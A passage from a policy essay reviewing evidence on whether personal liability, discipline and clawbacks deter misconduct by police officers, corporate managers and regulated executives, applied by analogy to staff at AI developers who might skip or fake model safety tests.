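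| | Sheriffs' offices, 1996–2002 | Sheriffs' offices, 2003–2015 | City departments, 1996–2002 | City departments, 2003–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent incidents per agency per year | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Officers per agency | 210 | 267 | 59 | 65 |
| Violent incidents per 1,000 officers per year | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

Sheriffs' offices recorded more violent incidents after the ruling, but they also had more officers, so the rate per officer hardly changed. At city departments, the rate fell by about a quarter. Much of the estimated effect therefore comes from the decline at city departments, and it relies on the assumption that sheriffs' offices would otherwise have had a similar decline. The researchers' model is more careful than this table because it compares each agency with itself and adjusts for local conditions. Its estimate is also similar when 2006, a year when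 incidents at sheriffs' offices jumped for no obvious reason, is left out.

The published version, Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport (2022), adds a check that counts only officers hired before the ruling. The effect persists, so an influx of more violent recruits can't be the whole explanation. The researchers take this as a sign that deterrence had weakened. Because the ruling changed the rules for every deputy, the estimate can't separate its effect on deputies who had already faced discipline from its effect on those who had only seen colleagues face it.

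Violence seems to have risen both at the 18 sheriffs' offices that had a union contract by 2006 and at the 38 that did not. Arbitration under a union contract can't explain the increase at the offices without one. That increase was smaller and of borderline significance, though the difference between the groups was too uncertain to be reliable. Dharmapala and colleagues suggest that sheriffs became more lenient because their deputies could now threaten to unionize. For example, some sheriffs may have begun to respect procedural rights that deputies already had under state law.

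At the offices that did sign contracts, arbitration would have come with other changes. Some Florida police contracts let officers challenge discipline before an arbitrator, but a contract in the city of Hialeah also blocked discipline if a non-criminal investigation took more than sixty days. Organizing a union may also make officers more loyal to each other and less willing to report a colleague. Unions tend to raise pay too, which may reduce misconduct because officers with better-paid jobs have more to lose. The 40% figure combines the effects of all these changes.

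*Do Police Unions Increase Misconduct?* (Goncalves, 2021) found no increase in misconduct from unionization. The study compared Florida city departments whose officers had voted for a union with departments whose officers had voted against one. It also followed larger departments across the country as they unionized, counting killings by police and cases in which the state revoked an officer's licence. The effects were small and statistically insignificant, and most estimates ruled out an increase of more than 10%. Unions did change the disciplinary system, though. Unionized departments were less likely to have a civilian oversight board, and their officers in Florida were more likely to have a lawyer in misconduct cases.

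Goncalves examined the effect of forming a union where most officers already had the right to do so, while the Florida study examined a ruling that created the right. If the threat of a union already gets officers most of the protection they want, forming one adds little. Goncalves also counted other kinds of misconduct, which may respond differently from violence. A true effect of about 10% would be at the edge of both sets of estimates, but neither study shows that this is the true effect.

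Goncalves mentions a third study, by Cunningham and colleagues, of laws that gave public employees bargaining rights in the 1960s and 1970s. Police killings of non-white people rose after those laws, but killings of white people did not change. Together with the Florida ruling, this suggests that the right to bargain can make police more violent, but the evidence on unions themselves is weaker.

Florida deputies already had statutory procedural rights before the 2003 ruling added to their protection. Most AI staff work at will, so a contract requiring just cause would change much more for them, and its effect on their conduct could be larger. The effect could also be smaller, because the ruling affected pay, politics and loyalty among officers as well as discipline, while an individual contract might affect only discipline.

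### What removing people achieves

Some reformers would rather remove dangerous officers than try to deter them. Schanzenbach argues that American cities can identify problem officers but rarely discipline or remove them, and cites a Washington Post investigation that found 1,200 officers in the 25 largest departments whose conduct had led to five or more misconduct payouts each.

The gains from removing the worst officers depend on what a city wants to reduce. The Northwestern brief estimates that replacing the worst 1% of Chicago officers who regularly deal with the public would have saved the city more than $6 million in payouts between 2009 and 2014. But a simulation by Aaron Chalfin and Jacob Kaplan estimated that if Chicago had identified its riskiest 10% of officers in advance and replaced them with officers of middling risk, the use of force would have fallen by only 4% to 6% over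 ten years.

If replacing the riskiest tenth of officers reduces the use of force by 4% to 6%, and the replacements use force about as often as the average officer, then the riskiest tenth had used it only 40% to 60% more often than average. The other nine tenths accounted for most of the force, and the replacements would have used some too. Chalfin and Kaplan conclude that systems for spotting risky officers should mainly aim to deter misconduct.

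The simulation concerns officers whom a department predicts will cause trouble, but a department may learn much more from proven misconduct than from a prediction. Measuring misconduct by payouts also gives more weight to rare and terrible cases, which may involve fewer officers than everyday force does. An AI developer that worries about a few disastrous breaches might therefore gain more from removing one reckless person than these figures imply, especially if that person can approve releases or copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. But removing a manager who approved an untested model to meet a release date may help less, because the replacement will have the same deadline.

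Removal also works only if the person can't repeat the misconduct elsewhere. A Florida sheriff can dismiss a deputy, but only the state can withdraw the certification the deputy needs to join another agency there. AI engineers don't need certification, so a developer that dismisses one for faking safety tests may move the risk to a competitor.

Arbitrators reinstate only a small share of American police officers. If replacing the riskiest tenth of a department's officers cuts its use of force by about 5%, as in the simulation, reinstating a much smaller group probably adds little to the total, unless its members are far more dangerous than the simulated officers. The harm to anyone a reinstated officer goes on to hurt still matters, but arbitration would affect the overall level of misconduct mostly by changing how likely other officers think they are to keep their jobs after misconduct.

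None of these studies follows officers after an arbitrator has reinstated them, or compares their colleagues' conduct before and after the award. Researchers could adapt Jordan and Kim's method to do this, using Minnesota's rotation of arbitrators to compare officers who drew a lenient arbitrator with similar officers who drew a strict one. Suspensions would be easiest to study because both groups would still be at work, and researchers could also look at the rest of each officer's unit. Minnesota alone has too few awards for the comparison to detect anything but a very large effect, so several states would have to adopt the same system.

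## How often regulators and prosecutors punish individuals in companies

An arbitrator may undo a punishment that a police chief has imposed, but in companies the more common outcome is that no regulator or prosecutor punishes any individual, even when the company has admitted a crime. The most useful counts come from American prosecutors and British financial regulators.

### When the company settles

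Under US federal law, a company commits a crime only if one of its employees does, so every corporate crime should have at least one guilty person behind it. Prosecutors often settle with a large company through a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. The company admits what happened, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and in return avoids a conviction.

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, Garrett (2015) counted 306 deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements between US federal prosecutors and companies from 2001 to 2014. Prosecutors also charged people who worked at the companies in 104 of these cases, or 34%.

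Those cases involved 414 people. Most were middle managers, but 26 were chief executives, 13 were presidents, 28 were chief financial officers and 59 were vice-presidents. These four groups made up about 30% of the total if nobody held two of these titles. Prosecutors won 266 guilty pleas and 42 convictions at trial. They lost about 15% of the cases through dismissals and acquittals, far more than usual in federal white-collar prosecutions. Appeal courts later reversed nine convictions. Of the 308 people convicted, 128 went to prison, for an average of 40 months. Judges also fined 144 people an average of $382,000.

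Nobody knows how many people at the 306 companies had broken the law. If there were five at each company, which is only a guess, prosecutors charged 27% of them, convicted 20% and sent 8% to prison. These figures cover only companies the government caught. If it catches one such company in four, a lawbreaker's chance of prison falls to about 2%.

Garrett's sample leaves out cases in which prosecutors charged individuals but not their employer, so it understates how often people face charges for crimes at work. It does show how often prosecutors settle with a company and charge no individuals.

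Garrett gives several reasons why so few people face charges. Prosecutors usually have to prove what a person knew or intended, which is hard when many people were involved in a decision. Some offences need no proof of intent, but a person who commits one may not deserve much blame. Sometimes the culprits are junior and the fault lies mainly in how the company operates.

A company's help also affects whom prosecutors charge. The company runs its own investigation, hands over emails and makes its staff available for interviews, while senior executives may control the negotiations. Garrett warns that these executives can avoid punishment while lower-level employees take the blame. At an AI developer, server logs would also lead prosecutors to the engineer rather than the executive who set the deadline.

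Federal judge Jed Rakoff has argued that prosecuting individuals would work better than imposing compliance programs on companies, which he thinks are often window-dressing. Garrett argues that prosecuting individuals cannot replace action against companies, because only the company can pay large fines, compensate victims and change its practices. He would have prosecutors defer a company's prosecution only if it helps to identify the people responsible.

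### A decade of changing instructions

The Justice Department has repeatedly changed what companies must disclose about individuals to get credit for cooperating. In September 2015 Sally Yates, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to give a company no credit unless it turned over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved. Her successor Rod Rosenstein narrowed the requirement in 2018 to people who were "substantially involved". Lisa Monaco, who became deputy attorney general in April 2021, restored the broader requirement that October. In September 2022 she pressed companies to hand over evidence faster, and told prosecutors to finish investigating individuals before settling with the company, or at least to have a plan to finish.

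The Department of Justice has since focused on rewarding companies that report themselves. Its Criminal Division revised its policy in May 2025 to give them a clearer route to avoiding prosecution. In March 2026 the department extended a similar policy to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company that reports itself but doesn't qualify for the full benefit can still get a large cut in its fine, a shorter agreement and no outside monitor, as Mondaq's *DOJ Doubles Down and Commits to Departmentwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* explains. The department says its prosecutors will continue to "seek individual accountability".

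This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's proposal to reduce penalties for companies that monitor their staff and report what they find. It could shift punishment from shareholders to the people who broke the law, since the company has a strong reason to supply evidence against them. But if prosecutors take the evidence and then charge nobody, both the company and its staff are punished less than before. Garrett (2020) reported in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* that penalties on companies were already falling before these changes.

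Garrett's count of individuals ends in 2014, before any of these instructions, so it can't settle whether they worked.

### Convicting the person in charge

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, US prosecutors don't have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. They need to show only that the executive had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. The doctrine applies mainly in food and drug law, and in some environmental law.

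Its best-known case concerns John Park, the president of a supermarket chain called Acme Markets. Federal inspectors found rodents in two of its warehouses, and the government wrote to Park, who said he had passed the problem to subordinates he trusted. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250. Executives can still defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

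Later penalties have been heavier. After eggs from an Iowa company made thousands of people ill in 2010, its owner, Jack DeCoster, and his son Peter pleaded guilty under the doctrine. Neither admitted knowing that the eggs were contaminated. Each received a three-month prison sentence, which an appeal court upheld in 2016.

A similar rule for AI would remove much of the difficulty of proving what an executive knew about a skipped test. It would also expose executives to prosecution for mistakes made by staff several levels below them. They might react with the excessive caution that Polinsky and Shavell predicted for employees who fear punishment, or they might just demand more signatures from engineers.

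### Giving every duty an owner

British financial regulators also make responsibility easier to prove by settling who is responsible before anything goes wrong. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that unless an individual is responsible, nobody is.

The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has covered banks since March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also covers smaller firms. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes how it works.

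Anyone taking a top role has needed a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. Some duties come with the job, so the head of operations, for example, is responsible for the firm's internal operations and technology. The firm must assign other duties, such as making sure its whistleblowing system works, to a particular senior manager. It also maps everyone's responsibilities, which should make any gap between two managers visible. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulator asks whether that manager took reasonable steps to prevent it.

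The firm itself must certify each year that people in risky jobs below senior manager level are fit to do them. When these people change employer, the new firm must ask for references covering the last six years, including any misconduct. A similar rule would make it harder for an engineer dismissed by one AI developer to move to another without the new employer learning of the dismissal.

### The failed migration at TSB

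In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system. The move disrupted its branches, website, mobile app and telephone service. According to The Independent's *Bank of England fines former TSB executive over 2018 IT meltdown*, many of its 5.2 million customers could not use their accounts.

Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for its compliance with the PRA's rules on outsourcing. The new system depended on SABIS, a supplier in the same banking group as TSB. Eight weeks before the move, TSB still had not ensured that SABIS managed its own suppliers in line with TSB's policy, The Stack reported from the PRA's notice. According to the Bank of England, Abarca did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing what SABIS could do or obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. The Bank also found that he gave too little thought to whether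 TSB should investigate further before he assured the board that the supplier was ready.

In December 2022 the two regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, according to Credit Connect's *Former TSB Executive fined over Senior Manager conduct rule breach* (2023). The PRA fined Abarca £81,620 in April 2023, almost five years after the migration, according to its *Final Notice* (2023). The fine would have been £116,600, but he received a 30% discount for settling early. TSB's fine was about 600 times as large as his. Lawyers at Linklaters called the case against Abarca the first action for breaching the conduct rules that apply only to senior managers.

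Abarca's case is the closest to the position of a technical manager at an AI developer. The PRA had to show that he failed to take reasonable steps, not that he lied or expected the system to fail. The equivalent at a developer might be a head of testing who tells the board that an outside laboratory has checked a model for dangerous abilities, without finding out whether the laboratory had the staff or time to do it. A regulator could prove that from emails and meeting records. But the PRA could make its case only because somebody had already written down that outsourcing was Abarca's job, and Stelling and colleagues found that AI developers often don't specify who makes the final decision.

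### How many British managers pay

Cases like Abarca's are rare. The FCA has published figures, in answer to a freedom of information request, on its investigations into senior managers suspected of breaching the regime's rules:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (January to October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Investigations closed | 6 | 10 | 16 |

Two of the 32 closed cases were no longer about the regime when they ended. Of the other 30, two led to a fine or public censure, none led to a ban, and 28 ended with no formal action. The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) notes that 93% therefore closed without action, although the FCA's chief executive wants only about a third of cases to end that way. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, admitted that the regulator had in the past investigated "pretty much every case that comes in the door".

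The FCA opened 68 investigations under the regime from 2017 until 2024 and issued final notices to two people, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. It fined one of them, former Barclays chief executive Jes Staley, £1.8 million and banned him from senior roles over misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley challenged the decision, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but cut the fine to £1.1 million.

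The FCA has started opening more cases. From November 2024 to July 2025 it began investigating seven senior managers, three of them chief executives, according to Ashurst's *A View From The Exchange* (2025). Ashurst suspects that they work at smaller firms. The investigations that the FCA closed in those nine months, including those into companies, lasted 62 months on average.

Five years of uncertainty punishes a person under investigation, whatever the outcome. Mark Turner of the consultancy Kroll told City AM that drawn-out cases can jeopardise careers without evidence of wrongdoing, and that legal costs may exceed the eventual fine. If most people investigated have done nothing wrong, long investigations add little to deterrence, because careful managers have almost as much reason to fear them as careless ones.

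The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the largest financial firms, has also brought few cases. In the nearly five years to late 2020, it opened investigations into 26 individuals. Firms must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules, and in about four and a half years they reported 16 cases involving senior managers. There are about 7,850 senior roles, so that is about one report a year for every 2,200. The PRA called the number "modest" but could not say what the right number would be.

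Firms cut pay far more often than the regulators imposed fines. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents after which they reduced a responsible person's bonus. The PRA found no clear sign that the regime had made these cuts larger or more frequent, as separate bonus rules were already in force.

The PRA still judged the regime a success, partly because 94% of the senior managers who answered its survey said it had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised some caution about that figure because the managers were answering their own regulator. It also sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, and a count of fines doesn't capture that use. When it finds a risk at a bank, it asks which senior manager will fix it, and about 70% of its supervisors said the regime helped them hold people to account.

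### The regime gets lighter

The British government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. Its paper *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) proposes taking the certification system out of legislation and leaving the regulators to decide what replaces it. Under the plans, firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval. Many firms said the yearly certificate had become a formality. A minority of respondents worried that accountability below the top level would weaken, or that a parent company could push through an unsuitable appointment.

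The bill had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026). The regulators have already relaxed some of their own rules. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reported that in October they proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA thinks would save firms £229.9 million a year. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned about letting companies vet some of their own senior managers.

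These changes may not affect deterrence much, provided the regulators keep the written statements of who is responsible for what. Abarca's case depended on such a statement and did not involve certification. Approval matters more for keeping unsuitable people out of these jobs than for deterrence. In the year to September 2020 the PRA formally rejected no applications, but firms withdrew 98. Some of those candidates had probably failed to convince the regulator, though others may have dropped out for ordinary reasons.

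In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the review found that responsibility usually stays clear when an AI system acts by itself under human supervision, but that the manager may struggle to show they had meaningful control. It is then hard to say what "reasonable steps" would have been. A manager at an AI developer whose agents test its models would have the same difficulty.

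### Engineers at a nuclear plant and managers at a mine

Safety regulators can also act against individuals. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The previous autumn, the plant's owner had persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to let the plant keep running past the date by which the NRC wanted it inspected. Some of what the owner had told the NRC about earlier inspections was false.

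The company paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors charged two of its engineers, Andrew Siemaszko and David Geisen, and a contractor. Juries acquitted the contractor and convicted both engineers, who received probation and fines of less than $10,000. The NRC's staff also barred each engineer from the industry for five years under its rule against deliberate misconduct.

Geisen appealed against the ban, and in 2009 an NRC hearing board overturned it because the agency's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. A jury had already found him guilty of much the same conduct. Siemaszko's defenders, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said the company had made him a scapegoat, because he had wanted to clean the reactor lid properly and his managers had not given him the time. An AI engineer who signs off a rushed test could end up in Siemaszko's position.

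Mining law reaches further up the company. Under the US Mine Act, a director, officer or agent who knowingly authorizes, orders or carries out a safety violation faces the same penalties as the company. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010, and the investigation that followed led to five convictions at Massey Energy, the mine's owner, and its subsidiaries:

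| Person | Position | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| David Hughart | President of a subsidiary | 42 months |
| Hughie Stover | Head of security at the mine | 36 months |
| Gary May | Mine superintendent | 21 months |
| Don Blankenship | Chief executive of Massey | 12 months |
| Thomas Harrah | Foreman who worked without a valid licence | 10 months |

Blankenship received one of the shortest sentences, though he had run the company. The jury convicted him of conspiring to break safety standards, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of the more serious charges. Stover received a longer sentence for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents. Prosecutors could prove those acts from the documents and his own words, and the law punished them more heavily than running an unsafe mine.

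### Two heads of security

Among technology executives, heads of security have recently faced the most personal risk. Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in 2016, when hackers stole data about 57 million users and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before. Instead of reporting the new theft, his team paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements falsely stating they had taken no data.

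Uber fired Sullivan in 2017. The company cooperated with prosecutors and avoided prosecution. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and concealing a crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick. An appeals court upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025.

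Tim Brown was in charge of security at SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers used to break into US government agencies. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and Brown for fraud, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, and Brown paid no penalty.

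Sullivan hid a particular event from an investigation. Brown's case depended on whether general statements about security were misleading, which is harder to prove. At an AI developer, the comparable acts would roughly be faking a test record and overstating how well a team tests, respectively.

### Who pays the fine and the lawyers

Even when a regulator wins a case against an individual, the company or its insurer may bear part of the cost. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. The company must reimburse the legal costs of an officer who wins. It can also pay an officer's legal costs during the case if the officer promises to repay the money if they turn out not to be entitled to it, and it can buy insurance for liabilities it could not lawfully indemnify.

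Companies sometimes regret promising to pay executives' legal fees. Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, stopped paying Blankenship's lawyers after prosecutors charged him, and in 2015 a Delaware judge ordered it to resume.

The FCA's rules forbid firms to pay FCA fines for their staff or to insure staff against them. US banking rules also stop banks from covering penalties that their regulators impose on staff. But firms can usually still pay their staff's legal fees, which in a long case may be much higher than the fine.

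Whether that weakens deterrence depends on whom the cost would otherwise fall on. Suppose that an investigation costs a manager $1 million in legal fees. A manager who approved a model without the required tests has a 10% chance of an investigation, and half of those investigations end in a $500,000 fine. A careful manager has a 4% chance of an investigation and never receives a fine. As before, the deterrent is the difference between the expected cost to the guilty person and to the innocent one:

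| Who pays | Expected cost if guilty | Expected cost if innocent | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager pays for everything | $125,000 | $40,000 | $85,000 |
| The company pays the lawyers and the manager pays the fine | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| The company pays the lawyers but recovers the money from anyone found guilty | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| The company pays for everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |

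In this invented example, recovering the money from guilty managers keeps most of the deterrent and costs innocent managers nothing. Delaware's promise to repay is meant to work this way, but it often fails because most cases end in a settlement. The manager may settle without admitting or denying the allegations, which leaves the company with no finding of guilt to rely on.

### Five years of litigation at Wells Fargo

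Staff at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, mostly to meet sales targets. Between 2011 and 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for this, mostly junior staff. It kept the targets, and staff continued to open fake accounts. The dismissals fit the complaint that companies punish the people whose names are on the paperwork.

Senior executives faced penalties later. The bank took back or cancelled about $69 million in pay from its chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. In January 2020 Stumpf settled with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, for $17.5 million and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt eventually paid the regulator $17 million, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received probation. Both lost about four times as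 much in pay as they paid the regulator.

Three other executives (two auditors and a risk manager) fought the regulator's charges. The Comptroller first sought a total of $7.5 million from them, then ordered them to pay $18.5 million five years later, in January 2025. They challenged the order in a federal appeals court. Unlike a police arbitrator, the regulator could increase the penalty, so they risked paying more by fighting the charges. But for those five years, other bankers could not tell whether the three would be punished.

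### What a low count can mean

Defenders of these systems argue that punishments may be rare because the systems deter violations. In Polinsky and Shavell's models, a threat of punishment that deterred every violation would never have to be carried out. A senior manager who knows they are responsible for outsourcing may check a supplier properly and so prevent a failure that regulators would otherwise investigate.

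Deterrence could explain some of the British figures, but not Garrett's. His 306 companies had already been caught, so deterrence had failed at all of them, yet prosecutors charged no individuals at 202. Difficulty of proof is a better explanation, and the large share of cases that prosecutors lost supports it. Prosecutors may also have settled for the company's money because it was quicker.

British regulators have less to prove, because they need to show only that a manager didn't take reasonable steps. Some of the 28 senior managers whose cases the FCA closed without action had presumably taken such steps, and Alder's admission suggests that the FCA should never have opened some of the other cases. Susan Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption sees the same record as weak enforcement. The counts fit either view, because they leave out breaches that nobody investigated. To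 test the two views, researchers have to compare what managers did before and after their personal risk changed.

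## Studies of whether personal liability changes what managers do

Laws and contracts sometimes change the personal risk for some managers but not for others in the same business. Economists call this a natural experiment. As in the Florida study of sheriffs' deputies, they attribute to the change only the difference that emerges between the two groups afterward.

### Bankers who married after the law changed

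In the 1860s, if an American national bank failed, its shareholders could owe its creditors an additional amount up to the face value of their shares. The bank's managers were usually shareholders. Traditionally, much of a woman's property passed to her husband when they married, so his creditors could take that too. New England states then passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's debts for couples who married after the laws passed.

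Suppose two bankers each had household wealth of $20,000, half of it from his wife. The one who married a year before the law could lose all of it, while the one who married a year after could lose only $10,000. Both stood to gain the same from a risky loan that paid off.

*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares New England banks between 1867 and 1880 by whether their managers married before or after a law that reduced the personal liability of newly married bankers. Banks whose managers married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most.

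Bankers who married later were probably younger on average, and younger managers may take more risks regardless of the law. But a young banker whose wife had little money gained almost no protection, so age alone would not explain why the effects grew with the amount protected. Men who married into money after a law passed may still have differed in some other way.

The marriage laws mostly changed *c*, the cost to the person in the expected-sanction formula, without altering banking rules or the chance that anyone would notice a bad loan. Indemnification has a similar effect because it also protects household wealth. The marriage-law findings are therefore good evidence that indemnification makes senior people less careful, at least when they would otherwise pay for losses themselves.

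### Nevada's 2001 law

American companies can incorporate in any state, and that state's law governs what managers owe the company and its shareholders. In 2001 Nevada greatly reduced managers' liability. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (2013), directors and officers owe damages for breaching their duties only if the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A chief executive who carelessly let a safety program collapse would normally not owe shareholders damages.

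The change took effect quickly and covered every company incorporated in Nevada, with no shareholder vote needed (*Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting*, 2021). Managers of existing Nevada companies therefore received protection without having to ask for it, which makes the law a better test than one that companies choose to adopt.

In 2001, Nevada changed its law so that managers remained liable for deliberate fraud but no longer for most carelessness. Donelson and Yust (2014), in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs*, compared Nevada companies with others before and after the change. Nevada companies lost value, especially those with weak protection for investors, and their operating performance worsened. They also had to correct their published accounts more often because of errors, which fits the change in liability well.

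Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value*, disputes the loss of value, arguing that Donelson and Yust had limited data and misunderstood how the law affected Nevada companies. If investors had expected managers to exploit their new protection, share prices should have dropped around the time the law passed. Eldar found no such drop at 106 Nevada companies. But Nevada companies tend to be small and their shares rarely trade, so a modest drop would be hard to detect.

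Eldar also estimated that Nevada law raised the market value of companies that chose it, relative to their assets, but that its average effect across all companies would be zero or negative. A small company whose managers own much of it may save more on lawsuits than it loses through weaker oversight. Warrantech, which moved from Delaware to Nevada, told its shareholders that it wanted to avoid frivolous lawsuits and attract directors who might otherwise refuse to serve.

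A law can also benefit shareholders while making managers less careful about everyone else. If an AI developer saves money by testing less and the harm falls on strangers, its share price may go up. The increase in accounting errors is therefore more relevant to safety than the argument over share prices. Eldar does not refute the increase, but suggests that companies with more corrections may be more fragile and have chosen Nevada for that reason.

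Barzuza (2012) worries about a more harmful kind of selection, in which companies whose managers most need supervision choose the state that supervises them least. Newer laws will make such selection harder to rule out. Texas now lets companies opt in to Nevada-style limits on liability, according to *Nevada v. Delaware* (2026). Researchers who compare companies that opt in with those that don't will struggle to separate the effect of the limits from the reasons for choosing them.

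### Clawbacks and corrected accounts

Clawbacks instead give managers more to lose. Under a 2002 law, the SEC could recover bonuses from chief executives and chief financial officers after misconduct led their company to correct its accounts. It had won only five such cases by September 2011. Meanwhile, many companies wrote clawbacks into their executives' contracts so that the board could recover the money itself.

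Chan, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions on earnings quality and auditor behavior*, followed 2,183 large and medium-sized American companies outside finance from 2000 to 2009. By the end, 343 had adopted clawbacks. These companies later had to correct 11.9% of the annual accounts they issued before adoption and 1.3% of those they issued afterwards.

Corrections also became rarer at similar companies without clawbacks, so part of this fall would have happened anyway. The researchers attribute about eight percentage points of the fall to clawbacks when they compare adopters with all other companies, and about six when they compare them only with closely matched ones. Either effect would be very large for a penalty that boards seldom imposed.

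Companies that adopted clawbacks had been slightly more likely than others to need corrections beforehand, which counts against the explanation that honest companies adopted clawbacks to advertise their honesty. But it also means that adopters' corrections might have become less frequent even without clawbacks, a problem that also affects the studies of police discipline. Chan and colleagues allowed for each company's corrections over the previous three years, which probably removes some of this distortion.

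Errors also take about 15 months on average to surface, so accounts from the last years of the study might still have contained undiscovered errors. The result held when 2009 was left out.

Fewer corrections may not mean fewer errors. Managers who will lose their bonus if the company corrects its accounts have a reason to resist corrections. Auditors may also have checked less carefully, since they charged lower fees and finished their reports sooner after companies adopted clawbacks. Chan and colleagues think auditors were responding to a lower risk of error, but auditors who check less carefully will also find fewer errors. An AI developer that announced a clawback for skipped safety tests, and then recorded fewer skipped tests, would face the same uncertainty.

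Voluntary clawbacks usually required misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the SEC to make clawbacks compulsory for listed companies even without misconduct, and the SEC adopted the rule in 2022. An executive can now lose pay over someone else's mistake. One SEC commissioner had called that unfair, and some economists expected companies to raise executives' pay to make up for the risk.

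### What managers did instead

Managers can inflate reported profit in two ways. They can change an accounting estimate, such as by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay, or they can change the business itself by postponing research, cutting advertising or offering discounts to bring sales forward. An aggressive estimate may later need correcting, which triggers the clawback, but postponing research is legal and never needs correcting, even if it damages the company.

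Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether clawbacks pushed managers from the accounts to the business. They matched 236 adopters with 236 similar companies that had no clawback, and estimated how far each company's accounts and spending departed from what was normal in its industry. The table shows how adopters changed relative to the matched companies:

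| Measure | Change, as a share of total assets | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that inflate profit | −2.0% | Yes |
| Spending on research, advertising and administration | −2.4% | Yes |
| Cash from operations, which discounts reduce | −1.4% | Yes |
| Manipulation through the business (the spending cuts and lost cash combined) | +3.8% | Yes |
| Manipulation of both kinds | +2.6% | Borderline |

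The increase in total manipulation became smaller and less certain when the researchers adjusted for how companies paid their chief executives, so the safer conclusion is that the total did not fall. Managers replaced the kinds of manipulation that the clawback punished with kinds it didn't. About 58% of companies that adopted clawbacks made this switch, compared with 30% of the matched companies.

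The companies that switched had higher profits and share returns at first, but both went back to their earlier level within three years. Biddle, Chan and Joo (2023) found a related change, in which companies with clawbacks moved investment from research to buildings and equipment. Accountants generally deduct research from profit immediately but spread the cost of equipment over many years, so the move protects this year's bonus.

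Some researchers suggest instead that clawbacks made managers more cautious and led them to cut wasteful research. That may be true at some companies, but cutting waste should have improved profits for longer than three years, and the switch was concentrated where managers were under the most pressure to meet short-term targets. Manipulation through business decisions rose by 3.9% of assets among fast-growing companies, compared with a statistically insignificant 1.3% among slower-growing ones. The pattern was similar for companies whose investors traded shares quickly.

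Clawbacks may have made some companies more honest. Fung, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Clawback Adoptions and Management Earnings Forecasts*, found that companies published more profit forecasts after adopting clawbacks, but only those whose reporting quality had improved.

### Displacement in safety testing

An AI developer could easily cause the same displacement. Suppose a manager would gain $20,000 by releasing a model on time, and can save the necessary four days either by skipping an automated test or by cutting short the open-ended search for dangerous behaviour. The expected sanction is $4,000 for skipping the test, because nobody checks the test logs very often, and $8,000 for cutting the search short, because colleagues may notice and complain, so the manager skips the test.

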